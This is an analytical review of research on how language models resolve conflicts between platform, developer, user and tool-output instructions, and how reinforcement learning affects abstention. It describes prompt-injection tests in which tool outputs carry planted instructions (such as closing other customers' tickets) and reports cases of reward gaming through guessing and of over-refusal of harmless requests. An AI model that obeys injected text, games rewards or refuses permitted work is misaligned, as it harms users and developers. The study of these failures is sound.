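Developers usually put standing rules in a *system prompt*, text that the model receives before the user's first message and that applies to the whole conversation. Suppose a company's system prompt tells the model to answer only in English, and a user asks for an email in French. The network's design doesn't give the company's instruction priority. Both instructions are tokens in one sequence, usually with markers showing who wrote each one, and the model has to learn from training that the developer outranks the user. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that DeepSeek-R1's published template has no marker identifying the system prompt.

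*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Bolliger and Jäger, 2026) gives the fullest version of the order. From highest to lowest, the levels are the platform's policies, the developer's system prompt, the individual user's settings, the user's message, and data such as documents and tool outputs. A model should follow every compatible instruction and, when two conflict, follow the higher-level one. The English rule therefore takes priority over the request for French, while the user's request takes priority over a line in a quoted web page that asks for German.

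Quoted text normally has no authority because it is included as information. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-BENCHMARK*, add that a higher level can delegate some authority to it. For example, a system prompt might tell the model to obey an authenticated permission checker. A document does not gain authority merely by claiming to contain an official decision.

### An English rule and a French request

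Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Control Illusion*, tested conflicts of exactly this kind. They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible constraints, such as English or French and capitals or lowercase. One constraint went in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, and each took both positions equally often. Applied to the email, their scoring works like this:

| Response | Score |
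|---|---|
| An email in English | Obeys the system prompt ($R_1$) |
| An email in French | Obeys the user ($R_2$) |
| An email in both languages, or a refusal with no email | Obeys neither ($R_3$) |
| A note about the conflict, then an email in English | $R_1$, and also counts as an acknowledgement |

The researchers remove any note about the conflict before checking the language. Because some responses obey neither constraint, they also compute the *priority adherence ratio*:

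$$\text{PAR} = \frac{R_1}{R_1 + R_2}$$

If a model wrote 40 emails in English, 50 in French and 10 in a mixture, $R_1$ would be 40% and PAR would be 44%. *Constraint bias* measures a model's preference between two constraints when both are in the user's message and neither has priority. It equals $(R_{c1} - R_{c2})/(R_{c1} + R_{c2})$, where $R_{c1}$ and $R_{c2}$ are the shares of responses that obey each constraint. A value of 0 means no preference, and 1 or −1 means the model always follows the same constraint.

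The first three columns of figures are for short prompts. "With emphasis" means the system prompt added the sentence "You must always follow this constraint". The last column is for system prompts without that sentence.

| | Obeys a constraint on its own | Obeys the system prompt in a conflict | With emphasis | Acknowledges the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 86% | 10% | 12% | 0.1% |
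| Llama 8B | 80% | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| Llama 70B | 90% | 14% | 32% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84% | 20% | 33% | 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85% | 43% | 49% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 47% | 64% | 12% |

A model that ignored rank and always wrote in English would have a PAR of 50%, because the system prompt specified English half the time. Qwen's PAR was 14% and Claude's was 24%, so these models behaved as if the user outranked the developer. GPT-4o-mini's was 48%, so it barely distinguished between the two.

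Models that acknowledged a conflict still didn't always obey the system prompt. In these cases, Llama 70B obeyed the user more often than the system prompt (38% versus 31%). GPT-4o almost never obeyed the user, but 51% of its responses obeyed neither constraint. Some of those responses may have asked sensible questions, which can't earn credit under this scoring.

Geng and colleagues also put both constraints in the user's message and attributed them to sources of different standing. When a CEO's constraint conflicted with an intern's, PAR rose to 54% for Qwen and 70% for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers suggest that models learn social hierarchies in pretraining more firmly than they learn the system prompt's authority in tuning. However, putting both constraints in one message also removes any advantage the user's message had, which alone would bring a model indifferent to the sources' standing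 to 50%. Qwen was barely above that, and Claude, at 32%, obeyed the intern more often than the CEO. Attributing a constraint to 90% of experts worked better, with PAR between 62% and 78%.

### Five tests of system prompts

All six of those models are from 2024 or earlier, and their developers disclosed little about how they trained them. Mu and colleagues did the training themselves, starting from base models, and measured the results on five main tests:

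- *Handwritten* cases from their own benchmark, RealGuardrails. The 239 user messages either fit or conflict with 14 realistic system prompts, and about half the cases add a list of banned words.
- *Distractors* from the same benchmark. These 504 cases show the model 5, 10 or 20 examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, to draw it away from its system prompt.
- *System-RuLES*, in which users try to make the model break the rules of a game or security task.
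- *TensorTrust*, in which the model must print "Access Granted" only when a user gives the right code. Attackers try to get in without the code or make the model reveal it.
- *System-IFEval*, which moves IFEval's constraints into the system prompt. Nothing conflicts here, so it tests only whether the model remembers the rule.

GPT-4o judged the first two tests and agreed with the researchers' own labels 94% of the time on a sample of 134 responses.

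A separate stress test added as many as 20 simple rules to the system prompt of a text adventure game. Every model's pass rate fell towards zero as the number of rules grew, even without conflicts. A model passes only if it obeys all the rules in a conversation, so one that obeyed each of 20 rules 90% of the time would pass only 12% of the time ($0.9^{20}$). Real system prompts in the study's collection averaged about five rules.

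For training, the researchers collected 1,850 system prompts that people had written for custom chatbots. For each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about five user messages that conflicted with it and five that were compatible, and GPT-4o wrote the responses. The researchers combined these 18,497 examples with others covering persona instructions, tool use, attempted attacks and refusals to make a mixture of about 151,000, which they call SFT+. Their ordinary SFT data had the same number of examples but only generic system prompts.

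The preference data contained about 30,000 pairs. In one third, GPT-4o wrote the preferred response and the weaker Mistral 7B wrote the rejected one. In another third, the rejected response followed a different system prompt, and in the last third, it answered a version of the request with looser constraints. The researchers trained on these pairs with DPO and with SimPO, a related method that drops the reference model and averages log-probabilities per token. The table shows the percentage of cases passed.

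| | Handwritten | Distractors | System-RuLES | TensorTrust | System-IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 8B**, SFT | 38.9 | 21.2 | 62.9 | 65.7 | 52.1 |
| SFT+ | 46.0 | 24.6 | 72.9 | 73.1 | 59.4 |
| SFT+ and SimPO | 48.5 | 28.4 | 72.7 | 73.4 | 63.2 |
| SFT+ and DPO | 64.9 | 66.7 | 72.7 | 77.1 | 77.9 |
| **OLMo 2 7B**, SFT | 25.1 | 20.2 | 48.2 | 52.8 | 35.1 |
| SFT+ | 31.0 | 26.4 | 76.9 | 64.1 | 44.5 |
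| SFT+ and SimPO | 33.9 | 28.2 | 79.4 | 64.3 | 46.6 |
| SFT+ and DPO | 45.6 | 49.0 | 69.5 | 68.8 | 64.9 |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B**, SFT | 26.4 | 21.6 | 44.2 | 49.2 | 50.9 |
| SFT+ | 37.7 | 31.5 | 64.0 | 63.9 | 53.8 |
| SFT+ and SimPO | 40.6 | 34.3 | 59.2 | 61.2 | 56.2 |
| SFT+ and DPO | 56.9 | 74.0 | 63.4 | 54.9 | 68.7 |

### Better data or a better objective?

The step from SFT to SFT+ changed only the data, keeping the objective and the number of examples the same. Averaged over the five tests, it added 7 points for Llama and 12 each for OLMo and Qwen. DPO then added another 17, 11 and 13 points, respectively, but this step also introduced the preference pairs, so the gain can't be attributed to the objective alone.

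Still, much of the gain probably came from the contrast with rejected responses. SFT+ had already trained the model on the preferred responses in the GPT-4o pairs, so only the rejected ones were new. The other pairs came from collections that SFT+ also drew on. The experiment lacks a control model that continues SFT on the preferred responses alone, the comparison that Ettinger and colleagues made for Olmo 3.

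SimPO trained on the same pairs as DPO but added only 2 points each for Llama and OLMo and almost nothing for Qwen, so the pairs alone are evidently not enough. But SimPO ran at a tenth of DPO's learning rate, because training became unstable at higher rates, so this doesn't show that its objective is worse at teaching models to follow system prompts.

Mu and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each stage alone and with both, which shows more clearly what each contributes.

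| | Handwritten | Distractors | System-RuLES | TensorTrust | System-IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 47.3 | 61.9 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 66.2 |
| SFT+ only | 50.6 | 29.2 | 78.7 | 77.1 | 64.3 |
| DPO only | 72.0 | 83.3 | 58.0 | 46.9 | 77.0 |
| SFT+ and DPO | 66.9 | 81.0 | 83.2 | 78.5 | 83.8 |

SFT+ produced nearly all the improvement against deliberate attacks, while DPO produced nearly all the improvement on realistic rules and distractors. This split closely matches the training data. The SFT+ data included attempted attacks and refusals, and two-thirds of DPO's preference pairs contrasted a response that obeyed a system prompt or constraint with one that didn't. The distractor result also fits Camassa and Shiller's finding that DPO helped OLMo 3.1 resist a pattern set by earlier answers.

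DPO made some results worse, which the averages don't show. On TensorTrust, Qwen resisted break-ins 76% of the time, up from 36%, but it admitted users with the right code only 49% of the time, down from 85%, and protected the code 40% of the time, down from 71%. It seems to have become less likely to grant access to anyone. Llama 3 8B improved against break-ins while still admitting 91% of legitimate users. On System-RuLES, OLMo got better at following simple rules that required an action but much worse at following those that forbade one (from 93% to 60%).

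### The system prompt as a constraint

Ordinary DPO and RLHF combine everything into one preference or reward, so a very helpful French email could make up for breaking the English rule. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *HIPO*, score the two separately. One judgement covers how well the response obeys the system prompt and ignores the user's request, and the other does the reverse. Training then solves

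$$\max_\theta \; J_{\text{user}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{sys}}(\theta) \geq 0.7$$

where $J_{\text{sys}}$ is the average score for obeying the system prompt, from 0 to 1, and $J_{\text{user}}$ is the average score for fulfilling the user's request, minus the usual KL penalty.

The algorithm adapts group relative policy optimization by comparing both of a response's scores with the group averages, which gives two advantages. It trains on $A_{\text{user}} + \lambda A_{\text{sys}}$ and adjusts the weight $\lambda$ as it goes:

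$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda - \eta\,(\bar r_{\text{sys}} - 0.7)\big)$$

Here $\bar r_{\text{sys}}$ is the current average score for obeying the system prompt, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. If the average falls to 0.6, $\lambda$ rises, which increases the penalty for breaking rules. Once the average is above 0.7, $\lambda$ shrinks, and the user's request has more influence on training.

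Chen and colleagues trained five small models on 1,800 prompts, half of which contained conflicts, and tested them on 200 more. The results for Qwen3-4B are typical. Each cell gives the score for the system prompt, then the score for the user's request.

| | Conflicting prompts | Compatible prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.64, 0.32 | 0.68, 0.39 |
| SFT | 0.61, 0.41 | 0.70, 0.61 |
| DPO | 0.65, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.42 |
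| Reinforcement learning, system score only | 0.76, 0.24 | 0.76, 0.26 |
| Reinforcement learning, user score only | 0.51, 0.77 | 0.62, 0.86 |
| HIPO | 0.70, 0.64 | 0.74, 0.77 |

HIPO clearly balanced the two scores better than training on either one alone. Its lead over SFT and DPO is less certain, because they were trained on fixed responses while HIPO was trained on scores from DeepSeek-V3.2, which was also the main judge in the test. Other judge models gave consistent results, but they may share some of DeepSeek-V3.2's biases.

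HIPO had small side effects in a test on Qwen3-1.7B with a safety-oriented system prompt. The model wrongly refused 8.6% of harmless requests, compared with 7.6% before training and 28.1% after SFT, and its general knowledge score fell by 0.3 points. The more serious limitation is that the constraint applies to average compliance. If the rule is to answer in English, a model could meet the 0.7 threshold by complying perfectly 70% of the time and answering in French the other 30%. That failure rate may be tolerable for a language rule, but not for a rule that protects confidential data.

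### Weighting conflicts by their seriousness

Bolliger and Jäger keep DPO but demand a larger margin when a violation is more serious. They number their five levels from 0 (the platform) to 4 (data and tool outputs). If level $i$ should prevail over level $j$, the loss for a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \Delta - \delta(i,j)\big), \qquad \delta(i,j) = 0.3\,(j-i)(4-i)$$

where $\Delta$ is the gain of the preferred response's log-probability over the rejected one's, as before. The offset $\delta$ grows with the distance between the levels and with the rank of the one whose instruction is at risk. It is 1.8 when a user contradicts a developer, 4.8 when a tool output contradicts the platform, and only 0.3 when a tool output contradicts the user.

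The offset keeps a pair influential for longer because the pair's weight in the gradient is now $\sigma(\delta - \beta\Delta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 5$, the weight is 0.38 under ordinary DPO, but would be 0.79 for the English–French conflict with the offset.

They compared this "bilateral" version with ordinary DPO and with a "linear" version that uses only the distance, $0.3\,(j-i)$. All runs used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with new markers for the five levels.

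| | Conflicts resolved correctly | Same conflicts in plain text | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.5% | 66.0% | 4.4% |
| SFT | 33.2% | 49.3% | 9.2% |
| DPO | 81.4% | 79.0% | 12.0% |
| DPO, linear | 71.9% | 84.3% | 2.4% |
| DPO, bilateral | 83.8% | 79.3% | 5.7% |

The main benefit over ordinary DPO is the fall in unnecessary refusals, from 12.0% to 5.7%. The 2.4-point gain in resolving conflicts could easily be chance, since each version had only one training run. Weighting by seriousness isn't reliably better, because the linear version resolved fewer conflicts than ordinary DPO. Bolliger and Jäger also report that the bilateral version lost a little robustness on TensorTrust.

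The first column makes the gain from training look larger than it was, because the original model had not been trained on the new markers. It resolved 66% of the conflicts when they appeared in plain text. The jump from SFT to DPO is also not a fair comparison of the two objectives, because the SFT stage mostly taught the model to recognise the markers and included only about 1,000 obvious conflicts.

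### How well models keep rules in 2026

McCauley and colleagues tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. In some conflicts, the user challenges a system prompt. In the rest, a tool returns an email, web page or file that contains an instruction the user never gave. The table shows how often models followed the higher-ranking instruction.

| | System prompt against user | User against tool output |
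|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

These figures are far above those from *Control Illusion*, but the tests differ too much for the comparison to show progress. Here a refusal can count as keeping a rule that forbids something, whereas Geng and colleagues would count it as obeying neither instruction. Refusals don't explain the successes against tool outputs, though. In a sample of 10,000 passing responses, a judge found that 96% had fully or substantially completed the user's task.

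Models were better at protecting information and resisting unauthorised actions than at keeping their answers in the form the user requested. When a tool output contained an instruction to respond in a different language, they kept to the user's request only 46% of the time, compared with 94% when the instruction was to close other customers' support tickets. Developers have presumably trained these models harder against actions that do obvious damage.

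Stricter wording helped up to a point. The second version of each system prompt added clauses such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule. The third also specified how the model should refuse.

| | Plain rule | Reinforced rule | Reinforced rule and scripted refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.2% | 93.3% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.1% | 88.6% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 33.1% | 70.6% | 82.0% |
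| Average of all 32 | 78.3% | 93.2% | 85.0% |

The third version also required the scripted refusal, so the drop in the last column doesn't show that models broke the original rule more often. A model that answered the French request with an English email would pass the first two tests and fail the third. Prescribing the exact refusal gives a model one more instruction to miss. For tool outputs, where stricter wording only added warnings not to trust them, average scores rose from 63% to 69% and then 76%. The benefit varied widely between models. Grok 4.20 went from 31% to 89%, while Nova 2 Lite started at almost the same score and reached only 35%.

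### Stray instructions in reference text

Reference material can contain instructions that nobody meant for the model, such as a colleague's note to "revise this paragraph" or a leftover label reading "Output as JSON". *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DistractionIF, a benchmark built from such cases. Each case gives the model a task, such as translation, and a text containing three stray instructions. To pass, the model must do the task, ignore all three instructions and keep the right format.

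Su and colleagues found that larger Qwen3 models did worse. With thinking turned off, the pass rate fell from 66% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 38% for the 235-billion-parameter one. They call this an inverse scaling law and argue that capable models read too much into incidental text. Their explanation is plausible. Farajidizaji and Raina found that larger models in the later Qwen3.5 family were much better at following unusual instructions, and a model that responds to more instructions may also respond to more that it should ignore.

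But the evidence for a law comes from one model family. The largest proprietary models in the same study generally did better, and large models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 almost never followed instructions in tool outputs in McCauley and colleagues' tests. Qwen3 235B did extremely badly in those tests too, so its problem may be its training rather than its size. The pattern also changed with thinking, which lowered scores for Qwen3 models up to about 32 billion parameters but raised them for the three mixture-of-experts models, including the largest. A small model may also pass partly because it fails to detect the stray instructions, much as GPT2-xl seemed robust to random words. Comparing each model's score with its own score on clean text would help separate these explanations.

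Su and colleagues tried to explain the trend with perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. They divided the perplexity of distracted responses by that of correct ones. The ratio fell from 2.24 for the smallest model to 1.30 for the 32-billion-parameter one. They interpret this as larger models losing the ability to tell the two apart. However, Qwen3 235B wrote all the distracted responses and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the correct ones, so the ratio may have fallen simply because text from another Qwen model is more predictable to larger Qwen models.

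A ratio of 1.30 per token is a large difference because it compounds over the whole response. If both responses had 100 tokens, the correct one would be more than 100 billion times as probable ($1.30^{100}$).

The ratio also fails to track Qwen3-8B's improvement after training to resist distraction. The training used reinforcement learning on 2,000 examples and rewarded the share of the five criteria that each response met. The pass rate rose from 54% to 66% when the task and text came in one message, and from 60% to 75.5% when the task was in the system prompt, with no loss on IFEval. On average, the trained model passed more often than the 0.6-billion-parameter model, yet its ratio had risen only from 1.45 to 1.51.

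## What does reinforcement learning do when an instruction cannot be satisfied?

Rewarding a model for passing checks makes it better at meeting constraints. But if every training problem has an answer, the same kind of reward makes the model less willing to say that a question can't be answered. Adding some unanswerable problems fixes much of this but usually lowers accuracy. Contradictory constraints are a separate problem, because developers tend to remove them from the training data.

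### Credit for meeting every constraint

Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, report large gains from this kind of training. They describe Amazon's recipe for turning GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open base model with 106 billion parameters, into an assistant. One stage uses about 14,000 single requests, each with two to six constraints, and 13,000 longer conversations. Python functions check requirements such as paragraph counts, and a judge model handles those that no program can check. If $s_k$ is 1 when the response meets constraint $k$ and 0 when it doesn't, the model earns a reward only when the product

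$$s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_K$$

equals 1. A response that meets five constraints out of six earns no more than one that meets none.

| Benchmark | Before this stage | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| IFBench (unfamiliar constraints) | 63.8% | 77.8% |
| Multi-challenge (long conversations) | 31.1% | 55.8% |
| AdvancedIF (complex instructions and system prompts) | 45.5% | 62.9% |

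The compared checkpoints are consecutive, so earlier training stages can't explain the gains. The 14-point rise on IFBench suggests that the training carries over to new constraints. However, Chang and colleagues screened their training prompts only for text that overlapped with the benchmarks, so some of the training constraints may have resembled IFBench's.

Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested transfer more strictly in *SciIF*. They trained Qwen3-8B on 910 science problems with rules such as stating units and checking boundary conditions, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning. They gave partial credit, with 70% of the reward based on the weighted share of rules the response met and 30% on a correct answer. On IFEval, whose constraints are quite different, the model's strict score rose from 80.4% to 81.7% after SFT and to 83.2% after reinforcement learning.

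That is a net gain of 15 prompts out of 541. The trained model passed 48 prompts that the original had failed, so it must have failed 33 that the original had passed. If training made no difference overall, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eight, so the evidence for transfer is weak.

The 48 new passes cluster in constraints that penalise extra "helpful" text, such as word limits, forbidden words and punctuation bans. When a prompt required the entire output to be JSON, a data format, the original model added an introduction and the trained one didn't. Reinforcement learning may therefore weaken some of the habits that make unusual constraints difficult to follow. Su and colleagues don't analyse the 33 new failures, which might show a drawback of the training.

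The choice of checks also affects how much the model writes. Chang and colleagues found that responses got shorter when the checks covered only required content. When they added about ten checks per prompt for optional content, the model wrote long, repetitive responses aimed at satisfying as many checks as possible.

Giving credit for each constraint can work better than an all-or-nothing reward. In *SEIF*, Ren, He and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with credit for each constraint it met. Switching to an all-or-nothing reward lowered the final scores on three benchmarks by 1.8 to 2.6 points. One likely reason is that more groups of responses then contain no success to learn from. If a model meets each of five constraints 60% of the time, independently, it meets all five only 8% of the time. A group of five responses, the size Ren and colleagues used, then has a 33% chance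 of containing at least one full success. With the 16 responses per prompt in the Rufus-Air recipe, the chance is 73%.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose every training problem has a correct answer, and a model earns 1 for giving it and 0 for anything else, whether a wrong answer or an honest "I don't know". If its best guess is right with probability $p$, guessing earns $p$ on average and declining earns 0. Guessing therefore earns more on average whenever $p$ is above zero, even if the model is right only once in a thousand attempts.

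Chang and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they trained their model to search the web. They initially gave it a small bonus for putting a final answer in the required format, but removed the bonus after the model learned to collect it by guessing without searching.

Adding unanswerable problems changes the calculation. Suppose declining one of these earns 1, while declining an answerable problem still earns 0. Let $u$ be the probability, given everything the model can detect in the prompt, that the problem is unanswerable, and let $p$ now be the chance that its guess is right if the problem does have an answer. Declining earns $u$ on average and guessing earns $(1-u)p$, so declining is better when

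$$u > (1-u)\,p, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad u > \frac{p}{1+p}$$

A model that is sure to solve a problem if it is answerable should decline only when $u$, the probability that the problem is unanswerable, is above 50%. If the model would solve an answerable problem only 20% of the time, it should decline once $u$ passes 17%. The reward therefore encourages declining on hard problems as well as unanswerable ones, which suggests that accuracy will suffer if the training data contains too many unanswerable problems.

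### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested both versions of this reward in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. To create unanswerable problems, they had OpenAI's o3-mini alter some of the originals, for example by deleting a necessary fact or making a condition vague. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

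Training on answerable problems alone lowered refusal rates on unanswerable questions for all four models, a loss Shi and colleagues call the *hallucination tax*. On UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems labelled by people, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined only 30% of the time even before training, and 8% afterwards.

In one example, someone writes down a set of consecutive positive integers and erases one, and the rest average $35\frac{7}{17}$. The task is to find the erased number, but the altered problem omits where the set begins. A model trained in the standard way assumed that there were 18 integers and answered 37. That answer fits the integers from 27 to 44, but erasing 21 from the integers from 18 to 52 gives the same average, so the problem has no single answer. A model whose training included unanswerable problems replied "I don't know".

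The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for declining them. Each table cell gives two results, the first after standard training and the second after training that included the unanswerable problems.

| | Qwen2.5-7B (base) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined, UMWP | 1% → 81% | 8% → 85% | 0% → 79% | 0% → 4% |
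| Declined, altered competition problems | 1% → 73% | 2% → 90% | 0% → 75% | 0% → 1% |
| Declined, unanswerable factual questions | 1% → 94% | 9% → 99% | 1% → 70% | 16% → 35% |
| Correct, school mathematics | 90% → 88% | 90% → 85% | 83% → 79% | 80% → 80% |
| Correct, AMC 2023 competition | 55% → 47% | 57% → 50% | 15% → 12% | 57% → 47% |

The three larger models learned to tell many unanswerable mathematics problems from answerable ones, because their accuracy on school mathematics would have collapsed if they had declined 80% of all problems. The AMC losses are harder to interpret because the test has only 40 problems. The smallest model lost 10 points on it even though it had barely learned to decline, so something else must have contributed.

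Shi and colleagues also conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, because training on mathematics made them decline factual questions too. But they tested only factual questions that have no answer, so they can't rule out a general reluctance to answer factual questions, which would also produce a score of 99%.

The share of unanswerable problems in the training data mattered a great deal. The middle column below applies the inequality to a model that can't tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones, so $u$ equals that share. The last column gives approximate results for the base Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over the unanswerable tests.

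| Unanswerable share of training | Declining pays if the chance of a correct answer is below | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | never | under 20% |
| 1% | 1% | under 20% |
| 10% | 11% | 80% |
| 30% | 43% | 95% |
| 50% | 100% | 95% |

If half the training problems are unanswerable, a model that couldn't tell them from the answerable ones would do best by declining every problem. Real models can partly tell them apart, so the effect should be milder. It was milder for Qwen2.5-7B, whose average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% with no unanswerable problems in training to 45% when half were unanswerable. For this model, making 10% of the problems unanswerable brought most of the benefit.

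Errors in the labels may also have made the models too cautious. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's altered problems and judged 87% correct. The rest included problems that still had an answer, and the reward would have taught the models to decline those.

### Rewarding an explanation of what is missing

Answering only "I don't know" does little to help a user who forgot to attach a report. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) therefore reward a model for explaining why it can't answer, as well as for declining. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, in which about 30% of the problems were unanswerable. Apart from a separate reward for correct formatting, the model earned the following rewards.

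| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" without the right reason | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know" with the right reason | −1 | 1 |

A small verifier model compares the explanation with a reference. If $q$ is the chance that the model gives the right reason, declining is better when

$$u\,(0.3 + 0.7q) - (1-u) > (1-u)\,p$$

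For a question that the model would answer correctly half the time if it were answerable, this requires $u$ to be above 60% when the model is sure to give the right reason, and above 83% when it can't give one. Under Shi and colleagues' reward, the threshold is 33%. The model therefore needs to be more confident before declining under the new reward, but the threshold is lower when it can say what is missing than when it can't.

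Liang and colleagues tested the model on about 2,900 questions, mostly from AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions.

| | Answerable: correct | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: right reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Before training, five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
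| SFT only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| SFT only, with more data | 47.1% | 24.1% | 78.4% | 63.6% |
| Full method, no unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Full method | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

The version without unanswerable questions is very good evidence for the guessing argument. It almost never declined anything, answerable or not.

Liang and colleagues' claim that their method preserves performance on answerable questions is true compared with the untrained model, but the version trained without unanswerable questions answered 10 percentage points more of them correctly. The full method also declined about 20 points more of the answerable questions than that version did, so roughly half of the extra refusals replaced answers that would have been right. Removing the penalty for declining answerable questions raised the share declined to 36%.

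The model seems to have had much of the ability to decline before training. Adding five examples to the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, raised the refusal rate on unanswerable questions from 9% to 59%. Part of that increase may come from formatting, because an "I don't know" counts as a refusal only if it appears in the required box. Still, the result fits the evidence from SFT that tuning often brings out an ability a model already has.

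The extra reward for giving the right reason had a modest effect, raising the share of unanswerable questions for which the model did so from 50.2% to 55.1%. Without the initial SFT, the share was only 8.5%, so the model learned to explain itself mostly by imitating examples. SFT on a larger set, with reasoning written by DeepSeek-V3, was better than the full method at declining and explaining, but its accuracy on answerable questions was 10 points lower, so reinforcement learning gave a better balance.

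### Does shorter reasoning help?

Models that reason at length notice missing information, but many answer anyway. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models from six families with their instruct versions. The reasoning models were worse at declining than at answering, even when the prompt warned that information might be missing, while the instruct models showed the opposite pattern overall. The reasoning models typically identified the gap within the first quarter of their reasoning and then carried on.

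Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning training. That seems right, but reasoning training isn't always reinforcement learning. At least one of the models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, learned to reason through distillation, which means imitating a larger model.

To discourage unnecessary reasoning, the researchers trained four small reasoning models with the reward

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5\,a - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}$$

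where $a$ is 1 for a correct answer or a correct refusal and 0 otherwise, $n$ is the number of sentences of reasoning, and $k$ is the first sentence that identifies missing information. A model that notices the gap in sentence 10 and correctly declines after sentence 12 earns 0.92. If it continues to sentence 40 before declining, it earns 0.63, and if it ends up guessing, it earns 0.13.

They compared this reward with one for accuracy alone and one that subtracted a simple penalty for length.

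| Reward | Average reasoning on unanswerable questions | Change in accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 1,261 tokens | – |
| Accuracy only | 1,170 tokens | −2 points |
| Accuracy with a length penalty | 243 tokens | −9 points |
| Accuracy with the new efficiency term | 591 tokens | −3 points |

All three rewards made the models decline unanswerable questions more often. The new reward raised correct refusals by about 15 to 18 points, depending on which of the paper's averages is used. But the accuracy-only reward also improved abstention and barely shortened the reasoning, so shorter reasoning can't be the main cause.

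A simpler explanation is that about 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, so a model that declined everything would be right about 60% of the time. Any reward for accuracy then strongly encourages declining. The efficiency term helps by roughly halving the length of the reasoning without the loss of accuracy that a plain length penalty causes. The training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks, so it isn't clear how far the improvement would carry over to other kinds of missing information.

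### Contradictory constraints

Supplying more information can fill a gap in an instruction but doesn't resolve a contradiction. The user who asked for exactly three bullets and five separate chapters has to give up one of the requirements. A useful response would name the two conflicting requirements instead of saying "I don't know."

Ren and colleagues have a precise definition of such conflicts because their training method tends to produce them. One copy of a model writes increasingly difficult instructions, and another learns to follow them. The writer gets more reward when the follower fails, so it could benefit from writing impossible instructions. To prevent this, a third copy filters the instructions. The writer gets no reward for a flagged instruction, and the follower never trains on it.

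The filter's prompt defines a conflict as a provable contradiction, such as requiring both one sentence and three paragraphs, or all lowercase text and a paragraph that begins with "Agreement". An instruction that is only difficult, such as covering many points in 100 words, passes the filter because a very concise response could satisfy it. The filter also has to state which constraints exclude each other and why. It agreed with human annotators on about 80% of 400 test examples.

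Removing the filter lowered the trained Qwen2.5-7B's score from 51 to 45 on CFBench and from 59.0 to 54.9 on FollowBench, both slightly below the model's scores before training. Training on contradictory instructions therefore seems to hurt performance, though the filter also removes other invalid instructions, which may explain part of the drop. These benchmarks measure how well a model follows constraints and don't test whether it points out a conflict.

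In the Rufus-Air recipe, Chang and colleagues drop any prompt that a strong model fails in all four attempts. If the checks are accurate, this should remove every truly contradictory prompt, even though the filter does not test for contradictions. It also removes some prompts that are merely hard. A prompt that the strong model passes 20% of the time has a 41% chance of being dropped ($0.8^4$). The researchers also reduce the number of conversations in which the right response is to decline, to avoid teaching the model to refuse too much.

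None of these studies tests how the trained models respond to contradictory constraints, so we can only infer what the models learn about them. Training includes no such prompts, so the reward never directly favours one response to a contradiction over another. The response should then depend mostly on the model's earlier behaviour and on what it generalises from satisfiable prompts. Training on those prompts probably discourages pointing out the conflict, because it rewards meeting constraints and often penalises commentary, which includes explaining a contradiction.

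Contradictory instructions that a filter misses may do more harm under partial credit than under an all-or-nothing reward. For the five-chapter request, a response with either three or five bullets earns 0.5, while asking which requirement to drop earns 0. Partial credit therefore teaches the model to satisfy one requirement without mentioning the conflict. Under an all-or-nothing reward, every response to such a request earns 0, so the model learns nothing from it.

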